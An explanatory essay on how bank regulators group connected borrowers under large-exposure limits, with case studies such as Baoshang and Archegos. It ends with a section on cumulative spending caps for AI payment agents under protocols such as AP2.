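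Much of what a bank needs to know is not in its files. The EBA wants banks to draw on "soft information", which loan officers and relationship managers learn from dealing with customers. The owner of a joinery may mention to her loan officer that one hotel chain now takes most of her work. If a colleague in another branch lends to the hotel chain, the bank can connect the two borrowers, but only if it combines what both officers know. The EBA therefore expects banks to look for connections as part of approving and reviewing loans.

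Banks must also use public information, including any public register entry showing that another bank has treated two clients as connected. Because links change, a bank must check for them again at each periodic loan review and whenever it plans to increase a loan substantially. Some links never appear in a share register. The EBA asks for particular care with shadow banking entities, which do much of what banks do but outside banking regulation. One such company may control another through a contract, or may feel obliged to rescue it because the two share a brand.

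The EBA concluded that the benefits of its guidelines would exceed the extra costs to banks, but it had only qualitative answers and did not quantify the benefits or the costs.

### Chains through firms the bank does not know

A bank may investigate two borrowers carefully and still miss a link between them that runs through companies it has never dealt with. The EBA gives an example in scenario Mm 1, which uses the construction group from scenario C/E 4. A's house builder, A2, buys nearly all the windows that B1 makes, and B1 controls B3. This time the bank has lent only to A and B3.

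Suppose a bank has lent 150 to A and 120 to B3, which cuts glass. If A fails, the trouble could pass through the house builder and the window maker to the glass cutter, and the bank could lose 270, more than its limit of 250. The EBA accepts that the bank might not discover this chain and might group the borrowers incorrectly.

The bank should still know that B1 owns B3, because it must find out who controls its customers, and A's consolidated accounts should include A2. Only the sale of windows is hidden. Asking the glass cutter's managers who buys from their parent company might reveal it.

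The EBA would expect the bank to make such an effort here, because both loans are far above 5% of its capital. The same is true whenever a missed link between just two borrowers hides a breach of the limit, because if two loans together exceed 25% of capital, at least one of them must exceed 12.5%. So a bank that never asked about connections should not be able to rely on Mm 1, which excuses a bank that looked hard and found nothing. If the bank later reads in a newspaper that the house builder is the window maker's main customer, it must use that information.

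### Looking through a fund to its assets

A bank that buys part of a fund is exposed to whatever the fund has bought. Suppose a bank with Tier 1 capital of 1,000 has lent 240 to an airline and put 40 into a fund, and half of the fund's money is in the airline's bonds. If the airline fails, the bank could also lose 20 through the fund, so its exposure to the airline is 260, which is over the limit.

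To catch such cases, *Exposure measurement*, a chapter of the Basel Committee's rulebook, requires banks to look through a fund to the assets inside it. A bank must do this for every holding in which its own share is worth at least 0.25% of its Tier 1 capital, or 2.5 for the bank in the example, and add that share to whatever else the same company owes it. It may count smaller holdings as an exposure to the fund itself. If its whole investment in the fund is below 0.25% of its Tier 1 capital, it does not have to look inside.

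In a simple fund, the bank's share of each holding is the same as its share of the fund. The calculation changes if some investors must absorb losses before others. In an example from the Federal Reserve, a fund holds $10 of one company's bonds, financed by $4 of junior notes, which take the first losses, and $6 of senior notes. A bank that owns half of the junior notes has an exposure of $2 to the company, because the junior investors together can't lose more than $4. If the bank also owns half of the senior notes, it has another $3 of exposure.

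Sometimes a bank knows that a fund it has invested in has large holdings, but not which companies they are in. It must then assign those holdings to a single imaginary borrower, which the Basel Committee calls the "unknown client" and the Federal Reserve calls the "unknown counterparty". The bank adds up these holdings across all its funds and applies the ordinary limit to the total.

In the Federal Reserve's example, a bank owns half of a fund that holds bonds from three companies the bank cannot identify. The bank's Tier 1 capital, inferred from the percentages, is about $2,080, so the 0.25% threshold is about $5.20.

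| Unidentified company | Fund's holding | Bank's half | Share of Tier 1 capital | Counts as an exposure to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10 | $5 | 0.24% | The fund |
| Second | $14 | $7 | 0.34% | The unknown counterparty |
| Third | $20 | $10 | 0.48% | The unknown counterparty |

The bank therefore has an exposure of $5 to the fund and $17 to the unknown client. The second and third companies may be unconnected, but the bank can't show this, so it must count them as one. If it didn't know the size of the holdings either, the Basel rule would assign the whole $22 to the unknown client.

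An exposure of $17 is far below this bank's limit of about $520. The rule matters for banks that invest heavily in funds whose holdings they can't identify. If the bank with capital of 1,000 put 30 into each of ten such funds, its exposure to the unknown client would be 300, over its limit of 250, even if the funds held the bonds of hundreds of unrelated companies.

Some American banks and trade groups thought this excessive. They told the Federal Reserve that the requirement could discourage investment in funds, and several wanted to drop the unknown counterparty altogether. The Federal Reserve kept the unknown counterparty but made compliance easier. Banks may rely in good faith on the most recent information available and estimate missing values as best they can. They may also be able to tell from the type of fund that it has no large holdings, as with a pool of thousands of car loans.

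Regulators can assume the worst about a fund that won't disclose what it owns, because a bank can refuse to invest in it. The assumption also gives the bank a reason to ask what the fund owns. The same assumption would be unworkable for ordinary borrowers, because a bank can never prove that two customers have no hidden link. If it had to presume a link, it would have to treat all its customers as a single borrower.

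The 0.25% threshold has the same weakness as the 5% one. A bank with capital of 1,000 could put 2 into each of 200 funds that all held only the airline's bonds. Each investment would be too small for the bank to have to look through the fund, but together they would expose it to a loss of 400. The Basel Committee requires a bank that does not look through its funds to be able to show that it isn't using them to evade the limit.

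Funds can also share a risk that doesn't come from their assets. If one manager runs five funds and commits fraud, all five may lose money. The Basel Committee generally requires a bank to add together its investments in funds with the same manager, unless, for example, the law requires someone else to hold the assets. The bank may not have to include a loan to the manager, because fraud inside the funds would not necessarily stop the manager from repaying it.

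The Federal Reserve is more lenient here. It had proposed counting anyone whose failure would reduce the value of the fund, but commenters objected that a bank could never identify all such people. Under the final rule, a bank has to consider only those with a contractual duty to provide credit or cash to the fund. This makes the rule much easier to apply, but it leaves out the dishonest manager.

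### What supervisors can check

Supervisors can rarely find the links that a bank misses, according to *Challenges in supervising banks' large exposures*, a study for the Financial Stability Institute by Pozdyshev, Svoronos and van Zyl (2023). Between November 2022 and January 2023, they interviewed ten authorities, including the Federal Reserve, the EBA, the PRA and supervisors in Japan, South Africa and Kazakhstan.

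Most of these authorities said they had limited capacity to challenge a bank's decisions about which borrowers to group, and no authority has enough staff to check every exposure at every bank. The bank combines many individual exposures before it reports the totals, and some supervisors receive only a name and an amount. Supervisors seldom discover a breach of the limit themselves, and when they do, it is usually during an on-site inspection.

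Reported breaches are rare in most of the countries covered. This is weak evidence that banks seldom miss connections between borrowers, because a bank that misses one does not know it has anything to report.

Supervisors are better placed to judge links that a bank has found and wants to disregard. The bank submits its reasons, and the supervisor studies the borrowers' ownership and finances, questions the bank and decides, often at a senior level. Approval usually comes with conditions and may need renewing every year. But the bank chooses which documents to send and can leave out unfavorable ones. The supervisor also has no fixed deadline, so its decision can come too late to be useful.

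Some of the authorities had seen borrowers that one bank treated as connected and another did not. Banks have different internal rules and may know different things about the same company, so a disagreement does not necessarily mean that either bank broke the regulations. The EBA leaves supervisors free to challenge such differences. They are also an easy way to spot a possible missed connection, because the bank that grouped the borrowers may have noticed something the other missed.

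Several supervisors compare how different banks group the same borrowers, often starting with companies in financial trouble or companies whose links a bank has misreported before. Some examine every new large exposure, and some look more closely at exposures just below the limit. Supervisors may also collect more than the Basel minimum of twenty exposures. The Federal Reserve asks for the fifty largest, and banks in the EU must report every exposure above €300 million, even if it is small for the bank.

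Pozdyshev and his co-authors suggest going further, with a supervisory database of connected groups and automatic comparisons between banks. Few of the authorities had tools for checking reported exposures automatically. The database could solve the problem in scenario Mm 1. Another bank that lends to the window maker probably knows who buys its windows, and if that bank had recorded the link, the first bank's supervisor could complete the chain.

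A shared list would have drawbacks too. A wrong entry could affect every bank that lends to the company, and banks might search less carefully for connections if they relied on the list. The list would also contain only links that at least one bank had found and been willing to declare.

### One bank that missed the link and one that did not have to find it

A bank can suffer the same loss whether it misses a connection between borrowers or ignores one, but the remedies differ. Better records may help a bank that doesn't know its borrowers are connected, but they do little for one that knows and lends anyway. Two banks that dealt with the GFG Alliance, the industrial group of the steel magnate Sanjeev Gupta, show the difference.

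Wyelands Bank, in Britain, is the clearer case of a missed connection. The PRA's final notice found that Wyelands had not identified that its exposures were "significantly in excess" of its large-exposure limits. This led to an unacceptable concentration of risk in GFG and counterparties connected to it. The PRA traced the failure to the bank's policies and procedures for identifying connected parties. The PRA had noticed problems with the bank's large-exposure reporting in late 2018.

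The rules were adequate. The control test covers companies that GFG owned, and the economic dependence test covers independent firms that could not have survived without its business. The bank did not need another bank's records, since it could have asked its own borrowers who owned them and who their main customers were. The supervisor did find the problem, so supervisors can detect connections that a bank misses, even if the ten authorities thought this unusual.

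Greensill Bank, in Bremen, Germany, had total assets of about €4.5 billion at the end of 2020, according to BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor. It belonged to the Greensill Group, which provided supply-chain finance, advancing money against companies' invoices. The bank's concentration in Gupta-linked assets was publicly reported while it was still operating. BloombergQuint's *Billionaire Greensill's German Bank Draws Regulatory Scrutiny* cited people who said that BaFin considered these assets excessive and was thinking about capping them. A Greensill spokesman replied that the bank met all regulatory requirements and that its trade receivables, the unpaid invoices it had bought, were fully insured.

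The German broadcaster DW reported that BaFin began examining the bank in early 2020, appointed a special commissioner in January 2021 and suspended customer transactions on 3 March 2021. BaFin denied that it had been slow. Meanwhile, a forensic audit had found that the bank could not prove the receivables it had bought from GFG existed.

That finding matters for how a bank counts its borrowers. Suppose a bank with Tier 1 capital of 1,000 buys invoices worth 300 from a steel company, which has billed 30 customers for 10 each. If the customers will pay the bank directly and the steel company has promised nothing, the bank has 30 small exposures. But if the invoices are fictitious, the customers owe nothing, and the bank has a single claim of 300 on the steel company, which exceeds the bank's limit of 250.

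Neither the control test nor the dependence test would reveal this, because both start from a list of borrowers and that list is wrong. The bank would have to check the invoices, for example by asking the customers to confirm them. Insurance might not help much either, since an insurer may refuse to pay for an invoice that never existed.

### Baoshang Bank and its 209 borrowers

Baoshang Bank, in the Inner Mongolian city of Baotou, split its lending to one huge borrower among many small companies. Regulators found that between 2005 and 2019 it made 156 billion yuan ($22.4 billion) of illegal loans to 209 shell companies, according to Caixin Global's *Five Things to Know About China's First Bank Failure in Decades* (2020). The conglomerate Tomorrow Holding controlled all 209 companies and the bank itself, and all of the loans went bad.

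When the state took over the bank in May 2019, it had shareholders' equity of 31.8 billion yuan on its books, according to Caixin Global's *How China Kept Baoshang From Setting Off Domino Effect* (2020). The loans to the shell companies were almost five times that amount. If equity is a fair substitute for Tier 1 capital, the Basel limit would have been about 8 billion yuan.

Each shell company's borrowing looked modest on its own, averaging about 750 million yuan, or 2.3% of the bank's equity in 2019. That is well below the level at which a bank must report a loan under the Basel standard, and less than half of the 5% threshold. Some loans must have been larger than the average, and a loan made when the bank had less capital would have been a larger share of it. Still, a bank that investigated only exposures above 5% could have overlooked most of these companies.

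Tomorrow disguised its ownership of the bank in much the same way. Zhou Xuedong, the central bank official who led the takeover, wrote that 35 shareholders belonging to Tomorrow together held 89.27% of the shares (translated in Pekingnology's *How Tomorrow Group's Baoshang Bank Failed*). On average, each held only about 2.6%. Ling (2020) argues in *Corporate Governance Is No Substitute for Effective Supervision Over Banks* that Chinese regulators had tolerated industrial groups as shareholders because they believed small stakes could not give control.

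The control test would have put all 209 companies in one group, since they had the same controller. The direct-benefit test for American national banks might have grouped them even if Tomorrow had found independent people to own the companies on paper, because that test depends on who ends up with the money.

But a test works only if someone applies it honestly, and at Baoshang the people who knew about the link were helping to conceal it. Zhou describes a chairman who ran the bank almost alone and acted as an agent of the majority shareholder. The chairman and Tomorrow labelled their own business "special" and kept the internal auditors away from it. Many directors took no part in decisions, and some had sold their support to Tomorrow. Managers set up their own companies to borrow from the bank, and 98% of those loans went bad too.

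Local supervisors did not provide a safeguard. *China's Graft Busters Reveal Shocking Corruption Among Local Regulators* (Caixin Global, 2021) reports that China's anti-corruption agency found five former banking regulators in Inner Mongolia had taken more than 700 million yuan ($109 million) in bribes, mostly connected with Baoshang. Zhou adds that some officials fraudulently obtained large loans from the bank through companies they controlled.

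By 2017 the link was also known outside the region. A task force that began investigating Tomorrow in May of that year found that Tomorrow had taken about 150 billion yuan from Baoshang since 2005. The bank stayed open for two more years while it and Tomorrow tried to raise money and prevent a run. *With Bank Lifelines, Regulators Weigh Stability Against Accountability* (Caixin Global, 2019) quotes a source who called the bank "a cash machine for Tomorrow Holding". In September 2019 the central bank said Tomorrow's stake was at least 70%.

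Baoshang's borrowers were connected to the bank as well as to one another. The Basel large-exposure standard covers links among a bank's counterparties, as Pozdyshev and colleagues point out, but it does not directly address whether a borrower is also the bank's owner or manager. Many countries have separate, stricter rules for loans to owners and managers, because these borrowers can influence the decision to lend. Those rules also rely largely on what the bank declares.

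The bank's capital figures were also unreliable, and a limit set as a share of capital works only if the capital figure is accurate. In a December 2015 disclosure, Baoshang reported that only 1.6% of its loans were in trouble and that its capital ratio was 10.82%. Inspectors later found a capital shortfall of 220 billion yuan, about seven times the equity on its books. If the bank had written off its loans when they went bad, it would have had no capital left, and the limit would have left no room for more lending to Tomorrow.

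Zhou wants supervisors to trace hidden shareholders and people who hold shares on someone else's behalf. He also suggests that supervisors could hire and pay the auditors, so that a bank could not buy a favourable report. That would probably have helped more at Baoshang than a longer list of connection criteria. But it would still depend on honest supervisors, and Baoshang had corrupted several of the supervisors responsible for it.

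### Archegos, where there was no link to find

The failure of Archegos Capital Management in March 2021 looks similar at first, because banks again did not see how much they stood to lose. Archegos was a family office, a private firm that invests the wealth of one person or family. It used borrowed money to make large bets on a few American and Chinese technology companies through several banks, and none of the banks knew how large Archegos's positions with the others were. Credit Suisse alone lost $5.5 billion.

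Archegos used total return swaps. In such a contract, the bank pays its client any gain in a share's value, and the client pays the bank any loss in the share's value, plus a fee. The client gains or loses as if it had borrowed money to buy the share. The bank usually buys the share so that it has the gains to pass on, and asks for collateral in case the client can't pay for the losses.

Suppose a client has swaps with five banks, each on shares worth 100 in the same company, and has given each bank 10 in collateral. The shares fall by 10%, and the client cannot pay. Each bank now holds shares worth 90 and collateral of 10, so it seems to have lost nothing. A bank that believes it is the client's only bank might expect to sell its shares for 88 and lose 2. But all five banks are selling, and if this drives the value of each bank's shares down to 70, each loses 20.

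Grouping borrowers would not have helped, because Archegos was a single counterparty that every bank knew by name. The large-exposure limit compares what a bank could lose on a client with that bank's capital. It does not cap what the client may owe to all banks together, so five banks can each be within their limits while the client's total debt is dangerously large. A database of connected groups would have revealed the danger only if it also recorded the size of each bank's position and the shares behind it. Without such a database, a bank could still have asked Archegos about its other positions, or demanded enough collateral to be safe without an answer.

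Credit Suisse had enough information of its own to act on, although knowing the other banks' positions might have made the danger more obvious. Pozdyshev and his co-authors note that the bank held too little collateral, failed to rein in Archegos's risk-taking and ignored its persistent breaches of limits.

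## Should connection be yes-or-no or a matter of degree?

A bank must add its loans to two borrowers together in full or not at all, although one company can depend on another to any degree. Suppose a bank has Tier 1 capital of 1,000, so its limit is 250, and it has lent 150 to a supermarket chain and 120 to a sauce maker. If the sauce maker gets 49% of its receipts from the chain, the two count as separate under the Basel receipts test, and the bank is well within its limit. At 51%, the bank has a single exposure of 270 and is in breach, though the risk has hardly changed.

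In the Basel Committee's 2013 draft, the test was whether "a substantial part" of one borrower's receipts came from the other. The final text made the cutoff sharper by replacing that phrase with 50%. The cutoff is less strict in practice, because at 49% the sauce maker may still count as connected under another criterion, and at 51% the bank may be able to show that the sauce maker could find other buyers. Pozdyshev and colleagues report that supervisors also sometimes accept that two borrowers are linked, but too weakly to form a single risk. So banks and supervisors do consider degrees of connection before they reach the yes-or-no answer the rule requires.

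### Measuring dependence by degree

The obvious alternative is default correlation, a number *r* that is 0 if two borrowers default independently and 1 if they always default together. If each has the same probability *p* of defaulting in a given year, then

$$P(\text{both default}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

The first term is the chance that both default by coincidence, and the second is what the correlation adds. Dividing the whole expression by *p* gives the chance that one borrower defaults if the other does, which is *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). For *p* = 2%:

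| Correlation *r* | Both default in the same year | One defaults if the other does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 0.63% | 31% |
| 1 | 2% | 100% |

A correlation of 0.3 makes a joint default about sixteen times as likely as it would be if the two borrowers defaulted independently. But the last column, the chance that one defaults if the other does, is closer to the Basel Committee's test, which is whether the other borrower would "very likely fail" too. By that standard, 31% is probably too low to connect two borrowers.

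A bank could use these probabilities as weights. It would suppose that borrower *s* fails, count its exposure to *s* in full, and count every other exposure in proportion to the chance that the borrower would fail too:

$$W(s) = E(s) + \sum_{v \neq s} P(v \text{ fails} \mid s \text{ fails})\,E(v)$$

If the supermarket chain's failure had a 49% chance of ruining the sauce maker, the weighted total would be 209. At 51% it would be 211, so the total no longer jumps at 50%.

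The table below shows the most the bank could lend to each of two equal borrowers under the weighted sum and under a yes-or-no rule that treats them as connected when the chance is above 50%.

| Chance that one fails if the other does | Yes-or-no rule | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 250 each | 245 each |
| 31% | 250 each | 190 each |
| 49% | 250 each | 168 each |
| 51% | 125 each | 166 each |
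| 100% | 125 each | 125 each |

The weighted sum is stricter than the yes-or-no rule about weak links and more lenient about strong ones, and the leniency is a problem. At 51%, it lets the bank lend about 330 to two borrowers who will more likely than not both fail if one does. The bank would then lose either 166 or about 330, and the weighted total of 250 is only the average of those losses. A limit meant to help the bank survive a bad case shouldn't be based on an average. However, the yes-or-no rule does worse just below its line, where it allows 500 to a pair with a 49% chance of failing together once one has failed.

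### What the weights would require

A bank would need a default probability for each borrower, which many banks already estimate, and a correlation for each pair. With 1,000 borrowers there are 499,500 pairs. A bank can learn almost nothing from the history of any one pair, because two borrowers that each have a 2% annual chance of default and a correlation of 0.3 would both default in the same year about once in 160 years, compared with once in 2,500 years if they were independent. The bank therefore has to pool the records of similar firms or infer the correlation from market prices. But pooled records don't capture specific links, such as a sauce maker's dependence on one supermarket chain, and most small firms have no market prices to use.

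Correlation also doesn't show which borrower depends on the other. Suppose a manufacturer has a 1% chance of failing in a year, and its supplier has a 4% chance and always fails if the manufacturer does. Their default correlation is only 0.49, because most of the supplier's failures have other causes. A bank that used the correlation as the weight would count less than half of its loan to the supplier, though it would be certain to lose that loan if the manufacturer failed. To account for direction, the bank would have to estimate each borrower's chance of failing if the other does, which doubles the number of estimates.

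### Why regulators prefer a yes-or-no answer

Some commenters on the draft American rule wanted the limit between the largest institutions to reflect reforms that had made those institutions less likely to default. The Federal Reserve rejected this in *Single-Counterparty Credit Limits for Bank Holding Companies and Foreign Banking Organizations* (2018), replying that such limits are simple and transparent, and "explicitly assume the default of the counterparty in question".

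Like the EBA's reply about repayment difficulties, this justifies ignoring how likely the first borrower is to fail, but not how likely a second is to follow. The better argument for a yes-or-no answer is that a supervisor can check it more easily. The Basel Committee warned in 2013 that if banks used their own models to measure exposures, errors in the models would affect the results, and banks might measure similar exposures differently. Correlations would be particularly easy to manipulate. In the example of two equal borrowers, a bank that lowered its estimate of the correlation from 0.3 to 0.2 could lend each of them 206 instead of 190, and the supervisor would have no record of defaults long enough to prove the estimate wrong.

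Banks have mostly asked for clearer lines too, rather than a sliding scale. The European Banking Federation, in EBF (2016), wanted "operationally manageable" definitions, and wanted banks to group only clients that in fact formed a single risk. Five trade associations set out the American banks' complaint that the control test was "highly subjective" in The Clearing House Association's *Comments in Response to the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2016). That complaint shows that a yes-or-no answer is easy to check only if the question is factual. A supervisor can look up who owns 51% of a company's votes, but whether a supplier would probably fail is a question about probability, even if the bank never writes down a number.

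Regulators have still allowed some use of models. The Federal Reserve lets banks measure their derivatives exposures with approved internal models, partly because the banks already use those models for their capital requirements.

### How correlation supports the 15% limit

Federal Reserve staff did use correlations to justify the stricter 15% limit between the largest institutions, in *Calibrating the Single-Counterparty Credit Limit between Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2016). They started with the prices of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a company defaults. The price rises when investors think default has become more likely, so if two companies' swap prices tend to move together, investors probably expect the companies to get into trouble together.

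The staff compared weekly price changes from 2006 to 2015 for 13 large financial institutions and 256 other companies:

| Pair | Number of pairs | Average correlation | 90th percentile | Used in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two large institutions | 78 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| A large institution and another company | 3,328 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

They then modelled a lender with assets of 1 and capital of 0.10. It has one loan of 0.025 (25% of its capital) and 0.975 in other assets. Both grow by about 1% a year on average, but the loan's value is three times as volatile because it isn't diversified. The lender counts as failed once its capital falls below 4.5% of its assets, since creditors usually withdraw their money before the capital is gone.

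If the loan goes to an ordinary company, the lender's chance of failing is slightly more than 1%. The staff calculated that a loan to another large institution could be about 17% of capital without raising that chance. This maximum fell to 13% with a correlation of 0.99 instead of 0.85, and rose to 23% with a correlation of 0.70.

The correlation in this model is between the loan and the lender's own other assets, not between two borrowers. This correlation matters because a large bank's borrower may fail just when the bank is weak and can absorb less loss. This makes the method compatible with the Federal Reserve's refusal to consider how likely a borrower is to default. The figures of 0.65 and 0.85 also differ from default correlations like *r* because they describe how values move together in ordinary weeks as well as terrible ones. If two companies' values followed a joint normal distribution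 with a correlation of 0.65, and each had a 2% chance of default, their default correlation would be only about 0.25.

The model is weak evidence for the 15% figure. The Basel Committee had already chosen that figure in 2014 (American Banker, *Tougher Basel Limits on What One TBTF Bank Can Lend to Another*), so the American staff were testing an existing number. Covas (2016), writing for the banks' own association in *TCH Publishes Research Note on the Methodology Used to Calibrate the Single-Counterparty*, objected that half of the model's parameters had no empirical basis. Covas added that the limit was inconsistent with the extra capital the largest banks must hold. To make the two consistent, regulators would have to raise the limit substantially or cut the extra capital roughly in half for most of these banks.

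A more basic problem is that the limit exists for cases in which a borrower suddenly fails and the bank may lose everything it lent, but in the model even a shock three standard deviations below average leaves the loan with about 77% of its value. The differences that produced the 17% figure are also tiny. On the staff's assumptions, moving a loan of 25% of capital from an ordinary company to a large institution raises the lender's yearly chance of failure from about 1.2% to about 1.3%.

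The staff had reasons outside the model to go below 17%. None of the large institutions defaulted during the period, government support had distorted the prices, and correlations would probably rise in a crisis. The failure of two such institutions would also do far more damage than the failure of one and an ordinary company. One commenter suggested a limit of 5%. The Federal Reserve considered going below 15% but decided against it to avoid restricting business that large banks need to do with each other. The 15% limit is therefore a compromise that is plausible given the model but not derived from it.

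The limit also protects less against correlated losses than the model implies. In the model, money a bank may no longer lend to one large institution goes into its ordinary, diversified assets. But the same white paper says banks can move the excess to other large institutions. A bank could lend 15% of its capital to each of seven of them, or 105% in all, even though the paper's own data show that their fortunes are correlated. The limit would protect the bank if one of them failed, but it could still suffer badly if something brought down several.

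Still, the method is easier to apply than giving every pair of borrowers its own weight. The regulator estimates the correlation once for a whole class of institutions, and the bank only has to check whether a borrower belongs to that class.

### When borrowers fail from the same cause

Large institutions are highly correlated mainly because they share things such as lines of business, customers and sources of funding. Common causes like these, unlike contagion, do not normally make borrowers connected.

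The bank's losses don't depend on this distinction. Suppose it has lent 130 to a car dealer and 130 to a restaurant chain in a region that relies on oil. If the oil price collapses and both fail, the bank loses 260, just as it would if one had caused the other to fail. The joint-default formula treats the two cases alike. If the limit is meant to ensure that the bank survives, it seems odd to count one loss of 260 and ignore the other.

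One defence of the exclusion is that common causes usually create weaker links. For example, suppose a slump comes one year in sixteen and ruins 32% of a region's firms, while no firm fails in other years. Each firm then has a 2% chance of failing in a given year, and the correlation between any two firms' failures is about 0.3. Even with a slump this severe, if one firm fails, its neighbour has a 68% chance of surviving. A supplier that has lost its only customer has a much smaller chance. Most links through a common cause would therefore fail the "very likely" test anyway, but some would pass it. If a port's fish stocks collapse, nearly every fish processor there may close.

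The stronger defence is practical. Take a regional bank with capital of 1,000 that has lent 10 to each of 900 local firms. If a shared region made borrowers connected, the bank would have a single exposure of 9,000, or 36 times its limit of 250. It would have to cut its local lending to that limit and find dozens of other regions to lend in, where it knew the borrowers less well. If a shared industry also made borrowers connected, a bank could no longer specialise in farming or shipping. Pozdyshev and colleagues note that banks in some countries may be concentrated whatever they do, because the whole economy depends on a few industries. And if every bank spread its loans in the same way, they would all be vulnerable to the same national slump.

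But the regional bank is in more danger from a common cause than from any one borrower. None of its loans is more than 1% of its capital, so it is well within the large-exposure limit. If a slump ruined 10% of the firms and the bank recovered nothing from them, it would lose 900 of its 1,000 in capital.

Regulators leave this danger to supervisory review, which the Basel rules call "Pillar 2". A supervisor looks at all of a bank's risks and can require more capital if its lending is too concentrated. This suits common causes better than a limit does, because the extra capital can rise gradually with the concentration, and a bank that can afford it can keep its specialism. So the rules allow for degrees when setting how much capital a bank must hold, but not when deciding who counts as one borrower.

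The weakness of these adjustments is that they depend on the supervisor. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision acknowledges that they are not harmonised across countries. In 2013 it said it would consider returning to other kinds of concentration in future work. Several mid-sized American banks failed in March 2023 after interest rates rose. Pozdyshev and his co-authors attribute the failures to reliance on large uninsured deposits and concentrated holdings of long-term fixed-rate securities, particularly government securities. A limit on losses from a borrower's default could not have prevented these failures, because they didn't start with a default.

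### Do connected borrowers really fail together?

Researchers have studied joint losses mainly by simulating them. In *Calibrating limits for large interbank exposures from a system-wide perspective*, Bátiz-Zuk, López-Gallo and colleagues (2016) made one bank fail in a model and traced the failures that followed, round by round, under different limits on lending between banks. Economists at the European Central Bank (ECB, 2018) used banks' large-exposure reports to map who had lent to whom, and stressed that the work depends on timely data. In *The UK Banking System's Global Network of Granular Exposures*, Covi, Brookes and Raja estimated the likelihood and severity of extreme losses using exposures that covered about 92% of the UK banking system's assets from 2018 to 2021, which is more data than any single bank could collect.

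Researchers can use these simulations to compare limits and see where losses might accumulate. The simulations are less useful for judging the connection tests, because a simulated failure spreads only through the channels the researchers built in. The Basel Committee and the EBA defend the tests mostly by reasoning about how trouble spreads.

A more direct check would use records of actual defaults. Researchers could compare pairs of borrowers that banks had grouped with ungrouped pairs of similar credit quality in the same region and industry, measuring how often the second borrower defaulted within a year of the first. Matching by region and industry would help to separate contagion from common causes. Pairs that one bank groups and another does not might be the most informative. If they defaulted together nearly as often as pairs that every bank groups, some banks would be setting the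 threshold for grouping too high. Joint defaults are so rare that one bank would probably have too few to study, but a supervisor that collects reports from many banks might have enough.

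## What do today's limits on AI agents add together?

An AI agent that can spend money needs a cap on its total spending as well as a limit on each purchase. AI agents are AI systems that take actions, such as buying or contracting, for a person or organisation, called the principal. Suppose a company lets its agent make any purchase under $200 without asking, and the agent buys fifty software tools at $150 each. Every purchase is within the limit, but the total is $7,500, which the company's managers would probably have wanted to approve.

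Like a bank's limit, a cap on the total requires someone to decide which amounts to add together. Current systems mostly add up the payments an agent makes under one permission, to one payee or on one task. A few also add up the spending of several agents, but none of the published rules described below groups merchants with the same owner.

Payment companies including Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate now give agents corporate cards to pay vendors, book travel and buy supplies, according to PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) reports that 61% of firms in one study reserved real-time identity checks for high-value or high-risk payments, so a long run of small purchases, such as fifty payments of $150, might never trigger one.

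When each payment is tiny, only a cap on the total is much use. Cloudflare, which provides network services to websites, lets site owners charge AI crawlers, which are programs that collect web pages. At one cent a page, a crawler that collects five million pages owes $50,000. Cloudflare leaves crawlers to set and enforce their own spending limits, according to its *Connect to Stripe*.

A limit on each purchase is still worth having, because an agent with only a total cap could spend all of it on one mistake. Neither limit controls what the agent buys. In an example from PYMNTS, a company approves a renewal with a named supplier, and the agent finds a cheaper quote from another seller. Buying from that seller would keep the agent within its card limit but exceed its authority.

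### One budget for each permission

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for payments by agents. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. In one example from the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user asks an agent to buy two concert tickets as soon as they become available, for no more than $1,000.

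The user may be asleep when the tickets go on sale, so AP2 splits the permission into two parts. The user first signs an "open mandate", a digital document that sets conditions for the purchase. When the agent finds suitable tickets, it signs a "closed mandate" with the exact price and seller. Other parties to the payment then check the closed mandate against the open one.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the conditions a user can set, including:

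- an amount range, which limits each payment;
- a budget, which limits the total of all payments under the same open mandate;
- a recurrence rule, which limits how often the agent may pay and can also limit the number of payments; and
- a list of allowed payees.

Suppose a user lets an agent make one payment a month for up to twelve months, with a limit of $100 per payment and a total budget of $1,000. If the agent pays $90 a month, it will have spent $990 after eleven months. The twelfth payment would be within the limits on amount and frequency, but it would exceed the budget by bringing the total to $1,080.

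The budget covers only one open mandate, and a user may sign many. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the agent could have finished its task. This is sensible because a stolen or misused mandate does less harm if it expires quickly. But a user who delegates twenty small tasks may then sign twenty mandates. If each allows $50, the agent can spend $1,000, and no single budget covers the total. The user did approve each mandate, unlike the company whose agent bought fifty tools without asking, but people who approve twenty small permissions over a month may not add them up.

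The specification is also unclear about when an agent may reuse an open mandate. To stop an agent from approving several purchases with the same open mandate, AP2 forbids it to present the mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. Read literally, this ban would rule out the monthly payments that the recurrence rule is meant to allow, so it probably applies only to mandates without a recurrence rule.

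Mastercard has published the specification of a similar scheme, Verifiable Intent, for others to use. A proposal on the website of the IETF, which develops internet standards, lists the scheme's payment conditions as allowed payees, amount ranges, budgets, recurrence and a reference to the payment mandate. These are almost the same as AP2's, and none concerns links between merchants.

### Who keeps the running total?

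A budget works only if whoever checks it can see every payment that counts towards it. *Cross-Merchant Budget Enforcement*, a contributor's proposal to the AP2 project, gives the example of a user who sets an agent a budget of $100, and the agent tries to spend $60 at each of two merchants. Each merchant knows only about its own sales and accepts the payment because $60 is less than $100, so the agent spends $120 in total.

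One of AP2's rules may narrow this problem. The company that supplies the card or account details for a purchase, called the credential provider, must also check the payment against the open mandate. If one provider handles both purchases, it can see that the second would exceed the budget. But a mandate can allow more than one payment method, such as a card and a bank account. These may come from different providers, and neither would see the other's payments.

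The contributor proposes a single budget authority that every merchant must ask before accepting a payment. The authority checks how much is left and sets the money aside in one step. Otherwise, two merchants could ask at the same moment, both learn that $100 was left, and both accept. Instead, the authority sets aside $60 for the first merchant, which leaves $40, and refuses the second. If the first payment fails, the authority releases the $60.

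The alternatives to such an authority have drawbacks. If the agent reported its own spending, merchants would have to trust it. If each merchant added an entry to a record that travelled with the mandate, every merchant could see where the user had shopped before.

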